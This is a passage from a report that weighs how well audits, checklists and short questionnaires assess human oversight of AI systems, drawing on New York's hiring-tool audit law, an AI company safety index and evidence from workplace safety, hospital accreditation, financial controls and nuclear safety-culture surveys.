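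One part of the index directly concerns the power to stop a system. The institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives, and it recommended that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. These findings are useful, though staff at Google DeepMind may know an answer that the company hasn't published.

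The grades depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. They rest largely on public material and a survey that only five of the nine companies completed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Future of Life Institute uses ten indicators for information sharing and only four for governance and accountability. A careful company that publishes little would therefore score badly. The institute also concluded that stated commitments at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI are an unreliable guide to what the companies do, which is a problem for an index that relies so much on public documents.

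The index also illustrates the weakness of compliance reviews, because a company can comply with its framework more easily after dropping a pledge from it. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if they approached certain danger thresholds.

### New York's compulsory audits

New York City has required AI audits for longer than any other jurisdiction. Its Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers employers who use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must check the tool for race and gender bias every year, and the employer must publish the result. The main measure is the impact ratio, the rate at which the tool selects members of one group divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool recommends 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women,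 the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators examined 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice to applicants that the law also requires. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out. An outsider therefore cannot tell which of the 373 employers that posted no audit were breaking the law. Some probably used no such tool, some may have decided that theirs didn't count, and some may have ignored the law. By November 2024, Gerchick et al. (2025) could find only 44 published audit reports in all.

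Published audits can also differ in scope and method. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules leave auditors to decide how they get access to the tool, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. The rules also don't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

The city also checked compliance poorly. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", partly because its compliance reviews were inaccurate. According to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, an anonymous web page and so a weak source, the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same group. If these figures are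 right, two teams applied the same short law to the same companies and got very different results, so writing the requirements down evidently didn't make the assessment reliable.

The law concerns bias, so these studies are only indirect evidence about oversight capacity. An employer could publish an excellent ratio every year without having anyone who can switch the tool off.

### The case for long checklists

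The best reason to use a long list is that assessors forget things. An assessor who asks the complaint firm only who can stop the tool will not learn that the supplier can replace the model without notice, or that nobody has tried the tool on complaints written in Polish. A good list would prompt questions about both. But a firm can satisfy the item about suppliers with a contract clause that requires notice of changes, even if the notices go to a mailbox that nobody reads. A list also covers only the failures its writers thought of, and Brundage and colleagues worry that audits will lag behind changes in the industry.

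Checklists also let assessors compare organisations. If one assessor asks a bank about its stop button and another asks a hospital about its logs, nobody can tell which has better oversight. When every organisation is assessed on the same items, a regulator can decide which to visit first, and a customer can choose between suppliers. But the scores may reflect paperwork rather than oversight. A bank with a large compliance department could easily outscore a small clinic where the doctor on duty can and does switch the tool off. The scores are useful only if organisations with higher scores also perform better, which researchers in other industries have been able to test.

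Written requirements can also become duties that a regulator enforces. A regulator would find it hard to fine a firm for an unconvincing answer to a question, but could easily fine it for lacking a log that the law requires. Under the amended AI Act, the EU's AI Office can fine companies within its remit for breaking the rules or supplying misleading information. If a company refuses an inspection or gives incomplete answers during one, the office can charge it up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover for each day it fails to comply. These powers would also make a single question more effective, because the company could no longer ignore it. But a firm threatened with a fine will tend to do the cheapest thing that meets the requirement. For example, it may install a stop button but still expect the night engineer to phone the product manager before pressing it.

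Finally, checklists make organisations keep records that an assessor can use later. A team can honestly complete a proof drill only if the firm has kept the records it calls for. One of the seven checks in Buscemi and colleagues requires the system's actions and decisions to be logged in a way that reveals tampering. A firm that met it would already have much of what the drill requires. The objection that a firm can meet an item only on paper is weaker for logs than for training records. A firm may keep logs that nobody can match to individual complaints, but an assessor can discover this by asking for one case. A training record is much harder to check, because the assessor would have to find out what the overseer does when the tool is wrong.

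## Do good audit results predict good performance?

If audit scores predict performance, a bank that scores 90 per cent on an AI checklist should catch its failing systems sooner than one that scores 60. Researchers have barely begun to test this for AI, but in workplace safety they have compared firms' audit scores with their later injuries. In the most direct test, firms with better scores did not reliably have fewer injuries.

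### Audit scores and injuries in Ontario

The Workwell programme in Ontario, Canada, audited firms on 122 items covering 17 elements of safety management. Researchers examined the later workers' compensation claims of 1,240 firms that had completed one or two of these audits between 2007 and 2010. They could not establish that firms with better scores later had fewer claims. They advised against treating audit scores as an early indicator of safety without supporting data.

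The items were at least consistent with each other. Within each element, firms that passed one item tended to pass the rest. Statisticians measure this with the Kuder-Richardson coefficient:

KR-20 = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/σ²)

Here k is the number of items, pᵢ is the share of firms that pass item i, and σ² is the variance of the firms' total scores. Suppose an element has five items and half of the firms pass each one. If passing one item is unrelated to passing another, the variance is 1.25 and the coefficient is 0. If every firm passes either all five items or none, the variance is 6.25 and the coefficient is 1. The coefficient was at least 0.83 for every Workwell element.

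A high coefficient means that the items probably measure the same thing, but that thing may be the organisation's paperwork. At the complaint firm, one diligent compliance officer could produce an AI policy, a governance chart, a set of training slides and a shutdown procedure in a month. An auditor would then tick all four items, and the results would be perfectly consistent, even though the tool was still marking injury reports as low priority.

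The Ontario result doesn't prove that the scores were worthless. Workwell chose firms because they had high losses, so the comparison left out most of the safer ones. This narrow range could have hidden a weak relationship between scores and later claims, but probably not a strong one. Suppose the correlation is −0.30 across all firms in the province, and scores vary only half as much among the firms Workwell chose. The correlation among those firms would then be about −0.15, which researchers could normally still detect quite easily with 1,240 firms.

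Repairs can also hide a relationship between audit scores and later performance. A firm that fails an audit may fix the problems the auditor found and have a safer year as a result. Its low score then looks like a bad forecast, even though the audit served its purpose. The same could happen with audits of AI oversight, so an assessor testing whether scores predict performance should record what each firm changed after its audit.

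The Institute for Work & Health's *IWH eight-item questionnaire may predict future claims rates* (2014) reports that an eight-item questionnaire predicted claims rates in a sample of Ontario firms, so a questionnaire evidently doesn't have to be long to give a good forecast.

Other safety audits have even less evidence behind them. *Measurement properties of occupational health and safety management audits* (Robson and Bigelow, 2010) found 17 audit methods with any research on how well they measure. Only three had been formally tested for agreement between auditors, and the agreement was often unacceptably low. Only one had been tested for whether its scores were related to other measures as they should be, and none for whether a firm would get the same score twice.

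When auditors disagree about the same firm, the result depends partly on who did the audit, and that part can't predict how the firm will perform. In New York's reviews of hiring tools, two teams reportedly reached very different results on the same companies, which suggests that AI audits have the same weakness.

### Accredited hospitals and certified firms

The evidence from hospitals is more encouraging. To accredit a hospital, outside surveyors assess it against published standards. Hussein, Pavlova and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, reviewed 76 studies from 22 countries. Excluding poor-quality studies, 15 found that accreditation improved patients' clinical outcomes, 5 found no effect and none found a negative effect.

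The tally makes accreditation look somewhat better than the detailed results do. Half of the studies of clinical outcomes measured how long patients stayed in hospital, and these consistently found a benefit. A shorter stay saves money and is often good for the patient, but it is a poor guide to whether the hospital catches its mistakes. The results on deaths and infections conflicted, and accreditation was unrelated to how many patients returned within 30 days. The lead author was affiliated with Saudi Arabia's hospital accreditation board, which has an interest in the result.

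Some studies of deaths test more directly whether scores predict performance. In the United States and Denmark, researchers found that fewer patients died in hospitals that complied closely with the standards than in hospitals that complied less well. Other studies of mortality found no relationship. If the positive results are right, one possible reason is that hospital surveyors examine care as well as documents, as the Joint Commission's surveyors do when they trace individual patients. This evidence would apply better to an AI auditor who followed individual complaints than to one who only read the policy.

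The choice between accreditors seems to matter little. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026) compared 946 large American hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with 97 accredited by DNV. The Joint Commission visits every three years, while DNV visits every year and requires hospitals to meet ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management. The two groups showed no statistically significant difference on 23 of 24 measures. The exception was the death rate from heart failure, which was 11.1 per cent in Joint Commission hospitals and 11.7 per cent in DNV hospitals. With 24 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one such difference. All the hospitals were accredited, so the study can't show whether accreditation itself helps. But it gives a reason to doubt that yearly visits are much better than visits every three years, though the two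 groups may have differed in other ways.

Researchers have also studied firms with certified management systems. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) compared companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that didn't, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and their sales and pay grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. A small effect on injuries is unsurprising, because ISO 9001 is about the quality of products and services.

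OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety, is a fairer test. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, found that American workplaces with fewer injuries were more likely to seek certification. Certification then reduced injuries and illnesses by about a fifth. This is probably the best evidence that such a certificate can be worth having. ISO 42001 is also a management system standard, so the finding gives some reason to hope that certification can help with AI. But the injuries were mostly everyday ones, which a firm can reduce with routine precautions. It may be much harder to prepare for an AI tool that fails in a new way after an update.

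The OHSAS study distinguishes between whether certified firms do better and whether certification made them better. Suppose careful firms have two AI incidents a year, careless firms have six, only careful firms get certified, and certification doesn't change how any firm performs. A customer who chooses a certified supplier will still get a better one. But if a regulator makes certification compulsory, the careless firms will get certified and continue to have six incidents a year, and customers will no longer be able to use the certificate to identify the careful firms.

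Only one of the 76 hospital studies was a randomised trial, so in most of the studies, better hospitals may have been more likely to seek accreditation in the first place. Levine and Toffel reduced this problem by matching firms on variables that included their injury costs over the previous two years. But a new chief executive might bring in ISO 9001 and better managers in the same year, and matching on past injuries would not show which of them helped.

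### What auditors look at

*Audit masquerade* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2024) helps to explain how a firm can score well on an audit and still have poor safety. The study examined 327 corrective actions, which are the repairs and changes that auditors request. The Safety of Work, a podcast that interviewed Hutchinson about the paper, describes a weak connection between the audits and physical improvements in safety.

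The audit reports came from one large organisation. Hutchinson told Kell, in *Audits, Culture, and the Reality of Workplace Safety*, that the auditors were very good at checking whether a plan existed and had been signed recently. They checked the vehicle management plan when the danger was a vehicle crushing someone, and the permit for working at heights when it was a fall. They almost never examined how people and machines were moving around the site that day, even in audits meant to cover the most important controls.

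The complaint firm's auditor could make the same mistake by checking only the policy on monitoring the tool. The auditor could instead spend an afternoon reading fifty complaints that the tool had marked as low priority. If three of them reported injuries, the auditor would know that the tool was giving some serious complaints low priority, which the policy could not show.

This evidence comes from a single organisation, and corrective actions don't record everything auditors notice. An auditor who sees a missing handrail may have it replaced on the spot and never write it down. But the pattern is easy to explain. Hutchinson told Kell that auditors may have only two days on a site and don't know the work well. A plan is quick to find and hard to argue about, while a site manager may dispute an auditor's judgement about whether drivers are careful enough. Some auditors told Hutchinson that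 observing work was not their job.

Firms adapt to what auditors check. Some building sites stop work on the day of the audit. Some Norwegian shipping companies buy standard safety manuals that are sure to satisfy an auditor, although many of the procedures don't fit their vessels. A firm could just as easily buy a standard AI governance manual.

A plan that satisfies an auditor can also make managers less careful. Hutchinson gives the example of the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand, where an explosion killed 29 men in 2010. The mine's ventilation plan appeared to follow the best international standards but could not work in practice. A manager who knew about the plan might well have worried less about gas than one who knew the mine had no plan. Similarly, the head of operations at the complaint firm might stop looking at the tool's mistakes after reading that the firm had passed an audit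 of its human oversight.

For *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) read 44 reports on major accidents for statements about what a better audit could have achieved. In some cases, the auditors had misjudged how serious a threat was. In others, a known problem got worse because the audit didn't lead to timely action. Some organisations were confused about what the audit was for. Auditors also sometimes concentrated on paperwork instead of critical hazards. In the clearest cases of false assurance, they missed a threat altogether while praising the site's performance, which Hutchinson and colleagues call "failing silently".

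Confusion about an audit's purpose is the easiest of these problems to detect. Hutchinson suggests asking a board what it thinks its audits do. If the directors say the audits check compliance with the organisation's documents, they are probably right. If they think the audits also test whether the controls work, someone should find out whether any auditor has ever tested one. This single question is also a useful test for a board that relies on an AI audit.

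### Piper Alpha

The Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea had a permit system to stop people from using equipment that was under repair. On 6 July 1988, maintenance workers took one of two pumps out of service. A separate crew removed the pump's safety valve for testing and fitted a metal plate over the opening. Each job had its own permit. The valve crew didn't finish by the end of the day shift, so their supervisor suspended the permit and left the valve off.

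That evening the other pump stopped and wouldn't restart. The night operators knew about the permit for maintenance on the first pump, but not about the missing valve. They decided to put the first pump back into service. According to Lord Cullen's public inquiry, gas most probably leaked around the metal plate and exploded. The fires that followed destroyed the platform, and 167 men died.

Occidental, which operated Piper Alpha, had a written permit procedure and safety staff who monitored the permits. Lord Cullen found that workers habitually departed from the procedure, and that managers took the lack of reported problems as a sign that it was working. A worker's death in September 1987 had already exposed weaknesses in the permits and in the handover between shifts. A government inspector visited the platform in June 1988, weeks before the explosion, and did not find the faults. Lord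 Cullen thought the inspections were too superficial to be much use as a test of safety.

An auditor could have read every permit on Piper Alpha and found most of them in order. The gap was between two permits, and it mattered only when someone on the night shift needed the pump. An auditor could have found it by pointing to a pump and asking the night operators to produce every permit that affected it, a demonstration request much like the proof drill.

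The complaint firm could have the same gap. Suppose an engineer switches off a filter for injury reports one day to repair it, and records this in the maintenance system. That night the tool crashes, and a colleague who uses a different system restarts it without the filter. Both engineers have followed their procedures, and an auditor who examined either system alone would find nothing wrong.

### Texas City

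On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a unit that made components for petrol. They pumped liquid into a tower for hours without letting any out. A faulty gauge showed a safe level, and a separate alarm failed to sound. The liquid overflowed into equipment that was open to the air, and the vapour ignited, killing fifteen people in and around nearby temporary offices and injuring about 180.

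An independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, then reviewed safety at BP's American refineries. Allford's *The process safety audit* quotes the panel's finding that the audits focused on legal compliance and on "verifying that required management systems were in place". The panel saw no sign that BP used audits to check whether those systems made the refineries as safe as BP wanted.

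An auditor can confirm that a refinery has a procedure for testing alarms, that the procedure has an owner and that someone reviewed it last year. None of this shows that the alarm on a particular tower will sound when the liquid gets too high. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, found that workers had reported the faulty gauge before the restart. It also found that staff often ticked off safety requirements they had not met, so an auditor who relied on those checklists could have recorded unmet requirements as met.

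Later the same year, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield depot in England, causing another huge explosion. A gauge had stuck, and a separate switch that should have stopped the flow didn't work. Allford quotes Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which found that the depot's audits had focused on whether a system was in place and had not checked whether people used it or whether it was effective. Two investigations in different countries came to almost the same conclusion about audits within a few years. Any AI checklist that covers only whether an organisation has a monitoring system is open to the same criticism.

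According to the Chemical Safety Board, some audits and surveys did identify serious safety problems at the Texas City refinery, but managers responded too little and too late. Allford reports that getting firms to act promptly on audit findings remains one of the hardest parts of safety auditing. A better auditor would not have helped at Texas City, because the managers already had the findings. When assessing an organisation's AI oversight, it is therefore worth asking for the last audit's three most serious findings and for proof that someone fixed them. If the same findings appear two years running, the organisation is not correcting the problems its audits identify.

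### The clean audits that nobody remembers

These accidents show how an audit can miss a danger, but not how often this happens, because people remember and write about a clean audit only when an explosion follows it. In this invented example, auditors visit 10,000 sites and pass 90 per cent of them.

| Audit result | Sites | Accidents per 1,000 sites | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 9,000 | 1 | 9 |
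| Failed | 1,000 | 5 | 5 |

A site that failed the audit was five times as likely to have an accident as a site that passed, so the audit was a good guide to accident risk. Even so, nine of the 14 accidents happened at sites that passed. A journalist could truthfully report that auditors had approved most of the sites that had accidents, and readers would wrongly conclude that the audits were useless.

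The accident reports have another selection problem. Hutchinson told Kell that he had gone through thousands of investigations and found only 58 that used the word "audit". He couldn't tell whether audits had played no part in the others or whether the investigators hadn't thought to mention them. Investigators also have the benefit of hindsight. After an explosion, they can easily see that the auditor should have asked about a particular gauge, but during the audit that gauge was one of hundreds.

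The same sort of misleading evidence is likely to appear for AI. If a company with an ISO 42001 certificate has a serious AI failure, critics will cite it for years, but one such case would show only that the certificate doesn't guarantee good oversight. To learn whether the certificate predicts fewer failures, researchers would need to compare the failure rates of companies with it and similar companies without it.

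### Missed weaknesses in company accounts

Financial audit comes closer to providing a rate. American law requires many listed companies to report each year on whether their controls over financial reporting have any material weakness, meaning a flaw serious enough to let a major error into the accounts. Larger companies must also get an outside auditor's opinion on the controls. *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) studied companies that later had to correct their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Only about a third had reported the weaknesses at the time, and that proportion fell over the study period.

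So for roughly two in three of these companies, the reports on controls would have given readers false assurance. The share may be lower among all companies with weak controls, because a company that reports a weakness early can repair it before it causes an error, and will then never appear in a study of corrected accounts. The study also can't show how many companies with clean reports deserved them.

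The result is still discouraging for AI audits. Financial auditors have detailed standards, long experience and a regulator that inspects their work, and investors can sue them. Someone auditing an AI system's emergency stop has none of these advantages, and often has no record of past use to inspect. The first generation of AI auditors will probably miss at least as many weaknesses as financial auditors do.

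### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The companies Rice and Weber studied had reason not to look very hard for weaknesses, since reporting one can upset investors. Auditors also have reason not to look very hard when the company they are assessing can replace them. A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies can't replace their auditors.

Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution. Normally, each plant chooses its auditor and pays the bill. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's environmental regulator on a trial that covered 473 plants over two years. About half of the plants kept the normal system. For the rest, the researchers changed several things at once:

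- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent other engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution. When the researchers had this pollution measured independently, the figure was 59 per cent. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant was within a limit.

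The plants then reduced their pollution, and the worst polluters made the largest reductions. Because the researchers assigned plants to the two systems at random, the improvement can't be the result of cleaner plants choosing stricter auditors. The trial is therefore good evidence that a change in auditing made organisations perform better, which most studies of hospitals and certified firms lack. It also suggests that the auditors had been able to measure accurately all along, so more training or a longer checklist would have done little about readings they had reason to falsify.

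The trial can't show exactly which changes mattered most, because the plants got them together. The auditors were also measuring something simple. If one engineer reports 140 milligrams of dust per cubic metre and another finds 300 at the same chimney, the regulator has good reason to suspect the first. But two auditors could honestly disagree about whether a reviewer has enough authority to stop an AI tool.

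Employers in New York choose the auditors of their own hiring tools, and companies that want an ISO 42001 certificate choose and pay the certifier. Both arrangements resemble the normal system in Gujarat. A regulator could assign AI auditors at random and pay them from a common fund without much difficulty, but it would also need a result that a second auditor can check. A practice stop would provide one. If the first auditor reports that the night engineer halted the tool in four minutes, another auditor can ask a different engineer to repeat the stop a few weeks later.

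## Do short questionnaires and single questions predict safety?

Asking a few people how their workplace handles safety takes far less work than a practice stop, which requires planning and an engineer's time. Researchers have tested whether the answers predict injury claims, hospital deaths and reactor shutdowns, and found that they sometimes do, but only weakly. In two studies that compared a short set of questions with a longer one, the short set did about as well or better. None of this research concerns AI, but it gives an AI assessor some idea of whom to ask and what to ask.

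### Eight questions about safety at work

The eight-item questionnaire that did well in Ontario comes from the Institute for Work & Health, a research organisation in Toronto, and the province's safety associations. One person at each workplace says how much of the time each statement is true, in steps of 20 per cent. One statement is that employees are always involved in decisions affecting their health and safety. Another, similar to Wallace's question about AI, is about whether the people in charge of safety have the authority to make the changes they think necessary.

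More than 600 workplaces answered the questionnaire in 2009. The researchers obtained compensation claims for 325 of them over the next three years and sorted these firms into four groups by score. The better-scoring groups had lower claims rates, even after the researchers adjusted for each firm's size, industry and claims over the previous five years. Without the adjustment for past claims, the result might have reflected only that firms with bad records score badly and continue to have bad records. Amick, the lead researcher, put the difference at 25 per cent fewer claims for injuries that kept someone off work (*Institute for Work & Health Organizational Performance Metric*, 2016).

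The main weakness is that the firms were volunteers. The Institute for Work & Health's *IWH Organizational Performance Metric*, a summary of the project, also gives 325 as the number of firms that agreed to take the survey a second time in 2012 and 2013. If these are the same firms, they volunteered twice. The relationship may hold among firms this interested in safety but not among firms that would ignore the questionnaire.

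A larger study in the Australian state of Victoria did not replicate the result. In *Early indicators of injuries and accidents at work*, De Cieri, Shea and colleagues (2015) invited 4,883 workplaces drawn at random from the state insurer's register, and 1,444 took part. Scores were unrelated to claims over the next 12 months. In some analyses, firms with higher scores had made more claims in the three years before the survey, perhaps because accidents had prompted them to improve.

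The Victorian researchers followed claims for only one year, and just 7 per cent of the workplaces had a claim that involved paid time off in that year. With so few claims, they could easily have missed a modest relationship. But their sample was closer to a cross-section of ordinary firms than the Ontario sample was, so the result is a good reason not to rely on the questionnaire's forecasts elsewhere.

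*Leading indicators* (Marino, McLeod and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial of the questionnaire in care homes and food manufacturers in British Columbia. Only 37 per cent of the care homes and 11 per cent of the manufacturers responded. The eight items were consistent with each other, but so were the items in the Workwell audit, which didn't predict claims. The researchers also set out to compare scores with claims, but their summary gives no result for this, and the project's page at the University of British Columbia lists no publications.

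Safety organisations have adopted the questionnaire anyway. Almost 800 construction companies in Saskatchewan have answered it, according to SaskToday, and the industry's safety association calls it an effective early indicator. The association ran the survey, so its opinion is not independent.

### Six questions against sixty

Nuclear power offers a better test of whether more questions help. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, studied safety culture, the shared beliefs and habits that determine how seriously an organisation's members treat safety. They invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each American nuclear site to complete a survey and got 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, or 97 per cent of the industry. The final survey had 60 statements in nine groups. Six of the statements concerned a "questioning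 attitude", for example whether staff promptly identify and report conditions that can affect nuclear safety.

The researchers compared each site's average scores with its record for the survey year and the following year. The table gives some of the correlations for the following year. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and −1 means that higher scores always go with fewer problems, in exact proportion. With only 63 sites, chance could easily produce a correlation between 0 and about −0.25.

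| Outcome in the following year | All 60 items | Six items on questioning attitude | Three items on personal responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety concerns that staff took to the regulator | −0.36 | −0.48 | −0.08 |
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.27 | −0.30 | −0.07 |
| Level of oversight by the regulator | −0.30 | −0.26 | −0.05 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.26 |
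| Power lost to unplanned events | −0.31 | −0.29 | −0.25 |
| Staff injuries | −0.25 | −0.33 | −0.14 |

The six items on questioning attitude correlated about as strongly as all 60 items with most outcomes. They correlated more strongly with allegations, the industry's term for concerns that staff took to the regulator. The squared correlation, which is the share of variation that two measures have in common, was 23 per cent for the six items and 13 per cent for the full survey. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 25. But questioning attitude was the best of nine groups of items on this outcome, and the best of nine will often look better than it is.

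Allegations are also the outcome most like the survey. People who think their colleagues ignore problems will give low scores and may well complain to the regulator, so the correlation is partly between two measures of staff opinion. The result for reactor shutdowns is weaker but more persuasive, because shutdowns aren't a measure of staff opinion.

Other groups of questions were poor predictors. The items on personal responsibility, such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", were unrelated to most outcomes. Almost everyone agreed with them (the average answer was 6.54 out of 7), so the answers could hardly distinguish one site from another. The items on training had the strongest correlation of any group with shutdowns in the year of the survey, at −0.46, but their correlation with shutdowns a year later was only −0.09.

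The safety agency in the Canadian province of New Brunswick wrote an 18-item questionnaire and asked the Institute for Work & Health to evaluate it alongside the eight-item version. People at 330 firms answered both. Firms that scored better on the eight items had made fewer claims of every kind over the previous five years, while scores on the 18 items were related only to claims that involved no lost time.

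This comparison is fairer than most because the same people answered both questionnaires about the same firms, but it has serious limits. The claims came before the answers, so the comparison couldn't test whether either questionnaire predicts claims, and 58 per cent of the firms approached didn't take part. The agency also mistakenly printed one of its own 18 items in place of one of the institute's eight. The institute was judging its own questionnaire against a rival. Amick said in OHS Canada's *Benchmarking Safety* (2013) that it wasn't clear why only the shorter questionnaire matched the claims.

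These results do not show that the eight questions predict safety better than the 122-item Workwell audit, even though both studies took place in Ontario and used compensation claims. Workwell chose firms with high losses, while the firms that took the questionnaire volunteered. Auditors scored the Workwell firms, but the questionnaire was answered by one member of staff at each firm, who had little to lose by admitting a problem.

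The audit and the questionnaire also have different purposes. An audit shows a firm what to repair. Amick calls the questionnaire a "thermometer", which indicates that something may be wrong but not what to do about it. A fair comparison would give both to the same randomly chosen firms and follow their claims for several years. Until someone does that, the evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that lengthening a questionnaire with similar questions often adds little. An AI regulator supervising 500 firms could reasonably use a short questionnaire to decide which to visit first, but would still need an audit to find out what was wrong.

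### Opinions about management and facts about the work

The best evidence on how to word a question comes from *Reliability and Validity of an Employer-Completed Safety Hazard and Management Assessment Questionnaire*, in which Moore, Wurzelbacher and colleagues followed 2,295 Ohio employers between 2012 and 2015. At each firm, the person who knew most about safety rated 30 statements, three for each of ten aspects of safety management. That person also ticked which of 32 hazards were present, such as confined spaces, loud noise or power tools.

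Only one of the ten management scales worked as expected. Firms that rated themselves highly on promoting employees' health had fewer claims. Firms that rated themselves highly on safety training, or on helping injured people return to work, had more claims. The researchers found that claims in one year predicted better ratings later, so these firms had probably improved both after a bad year.

Even the one success may be due to chance. Moore and colleagues tested ten scales against six measures of the number and cost of claims, making 60 tests. If none of the scales were related to claims, about three tests would still appear significant, and roughly that many did.

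The hazards performed much better, with 12 of the 32 associated with more or costlier claims, as expected. Three were associated with fewer or less costly claims, including prolonged computer work, which is unsurprising because office work is fairly safe. With 32 hazards and six measures, chance would produce about five significant results in the expected direction, but the researchers found at least 16.

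Hazards are better to ask about because two managers who disagree about whether their firm's training is good will probably still agree on whether anyone there does welding. But the answer mostly shows how dangerous the work is. A firm that welds will have more burns than one that doesn't, even if its safety management is excellent. Similarly, someone assessing AI oversight could ask whether a hiring tool sends rejection letters before anyone has read them. A "yes" would probably predict more harm, but the employer might still be very good at noticing mistakes and stopping the tool.

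Concrete questions can cover protection as well as danger. The Institute for Work & Health's *IWH tool comes out ahead in Australian study* (2023) describes a comparison of five short questionnaires among 2,053 workers in Victoria. The questionnaire that did best on physical injuries covered exposure to common hazards together with a lack of protection against them. Workers it rated high-risk were 2.9 times as likely as the others to have had an injury in the past year, against 2.3 times for the eight-item questionnaire. However, the workers reported their own injuries in the same survey, and someone who has recently been injured is more likely to remember that conditions were unsafe.

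General statements about authority seem particularly easy to agree with. In the earlier Victorian study, De Cieri and colleagues tried two sets of answer options, one of which used percentages. With the percentage options, the statement that those in charge of safety have the authority they need scored an average of 4.8 out of 5, the highest of the eight statements. The statement that the workplace has regular formal safety audits scored 3.1, the lowest. Respondents can't easily exaggerate about audits, because whether an audit took place is a matter of fact.

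The complaint firm would probably also get the top score on authority. Its head of operations would honestly say that the managers can stop the tool, but the night engineer would wait for permission. Wallace's question is better than the general statement because the answer has to be a name. Rosenbacke and colleagues demand something more concrete still, a stop that someone has used or tested.

### Whom to ask

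The National Health Service in England asks both staff and patients how likely they would be to recommend the organisation to friends and family who needed care. Borrelli, Birch and Spencer (2023), in *How does staff and patient feedback on hospital quality relate to mortality*, compared the answers at 128 hospital providers over three years with each provider's mortality ratio, which is the number of deaths divided by the number expected from the patients' characteristics.

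Mortality was slightly lower where more staff would recommend the hospital. An increase of ten percentage points in the share who would do so was associated with about 0.3 fewer deaths for every 100 expected. Patients' answers were unrelated to mortality. The staff model accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in mortality, including the contribution of the year, the season and the response rate. An inspector who judged hospitals on the staff question alone would often rank a good hospital below a bad one.

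One reason for the difference is that patients nearly all gave the same answer. On average, 95.5 per cent of them recommended their hospital, and no hospital scored below 83 per cent. Among staff, the average was 76.8 per cent and the range was 36 to 100. Staff also see things that patients don't, such as how many nurses are on duty at night. Borrelli and colleagues suggest that understaffing could both worry staff and raise mortality. The question would then work because staff know about the cause. Alternatively, staff may have read their hospital's published mortality figures.

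The complaint firm's customers are in much the same position as the patients. A customer whose injury report goes to the bottom of the pile learns only that the reply is slow. The staff who read the complaints afterwards are much more likely to know that the tool gets some of them wrong.

The hospital question becomes more useful when the interviewer follows it up. In interviews for *The friends and family test* (2014), Dixon-Woods, Minion and colleagues asked 168 clinicians, managers and senior figures in the health service what would concern them most if a friend or relative were treated in their organisation. About a quarter had no worries, and 12 people said everything would worry them. Most of the rest thought care was good in some places and unreliable in others, and could be very specific. One chief executive knew which wards were having difficulties and would worry about whether a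 friend there would get medicines on time.

These interviews show how much a score leaves out, though they can't show whether hospitals with more worried staff have worse results. An assessor could ask the complaint firm's staff whether they would want a relative's complaint to go through the tool, and what would worry them about it. An answer such as "It can't cope with long emails" would give the assessor a specific problem to test right away.

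People in charge of safety tend to give higher scores than others. A member of the team behind the eight-item questionnaire told OHS Canada that senior safety professionals scored their firms highest, and that people gave higher scores over the phone than in group meetings. Other studies found little difference between managers and workers on average, but the two can still disagree about the same firm. In New Brunswick, a firm's manager and employee gave it the same score 60 per cent of the time. The manager's score was higher in 23 per cent of cases and the employee's in 16 per cent, so the differences largely cancelled out in the average. The Institute for Work & Health advised the agency to ask people at several levels of each firm, and thought that three might be enough.

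Who will see the answers also matters. The Ohio employers had to send theirs to their insurer to qualify for grants and other incentives, and on each of the 30 management statements, more than 15 per cent of responses gave the top rating. Moore and colleagues suspect that firms were trying to make a good impression. They suggest letting front-line employees answer anonymously and comparing the results with the managers' ratings.

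Voluntary surveys can also be too favourable if less satisfied people don't answer them. Staff at the English hospitals were asked the recommendation question four times a year, once as part of a larger staff survey. In that survey, the response rate rose to 44 per cent, compared with an average of 19 per cent over the whole period, and the share who would recommend their hospital fell to 70 per cent, from 80 per cent in spring. Borrelli and colleagues think less satisfied staff may not have bothered to answer the shorter surveys. An AI assessor who emails a voluntary questionnaire to a whole company should expect the same problem. It would probably be better to pick a few people at random and make sure nearly all of them answer.

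### The survey on the Deepwater Horizon

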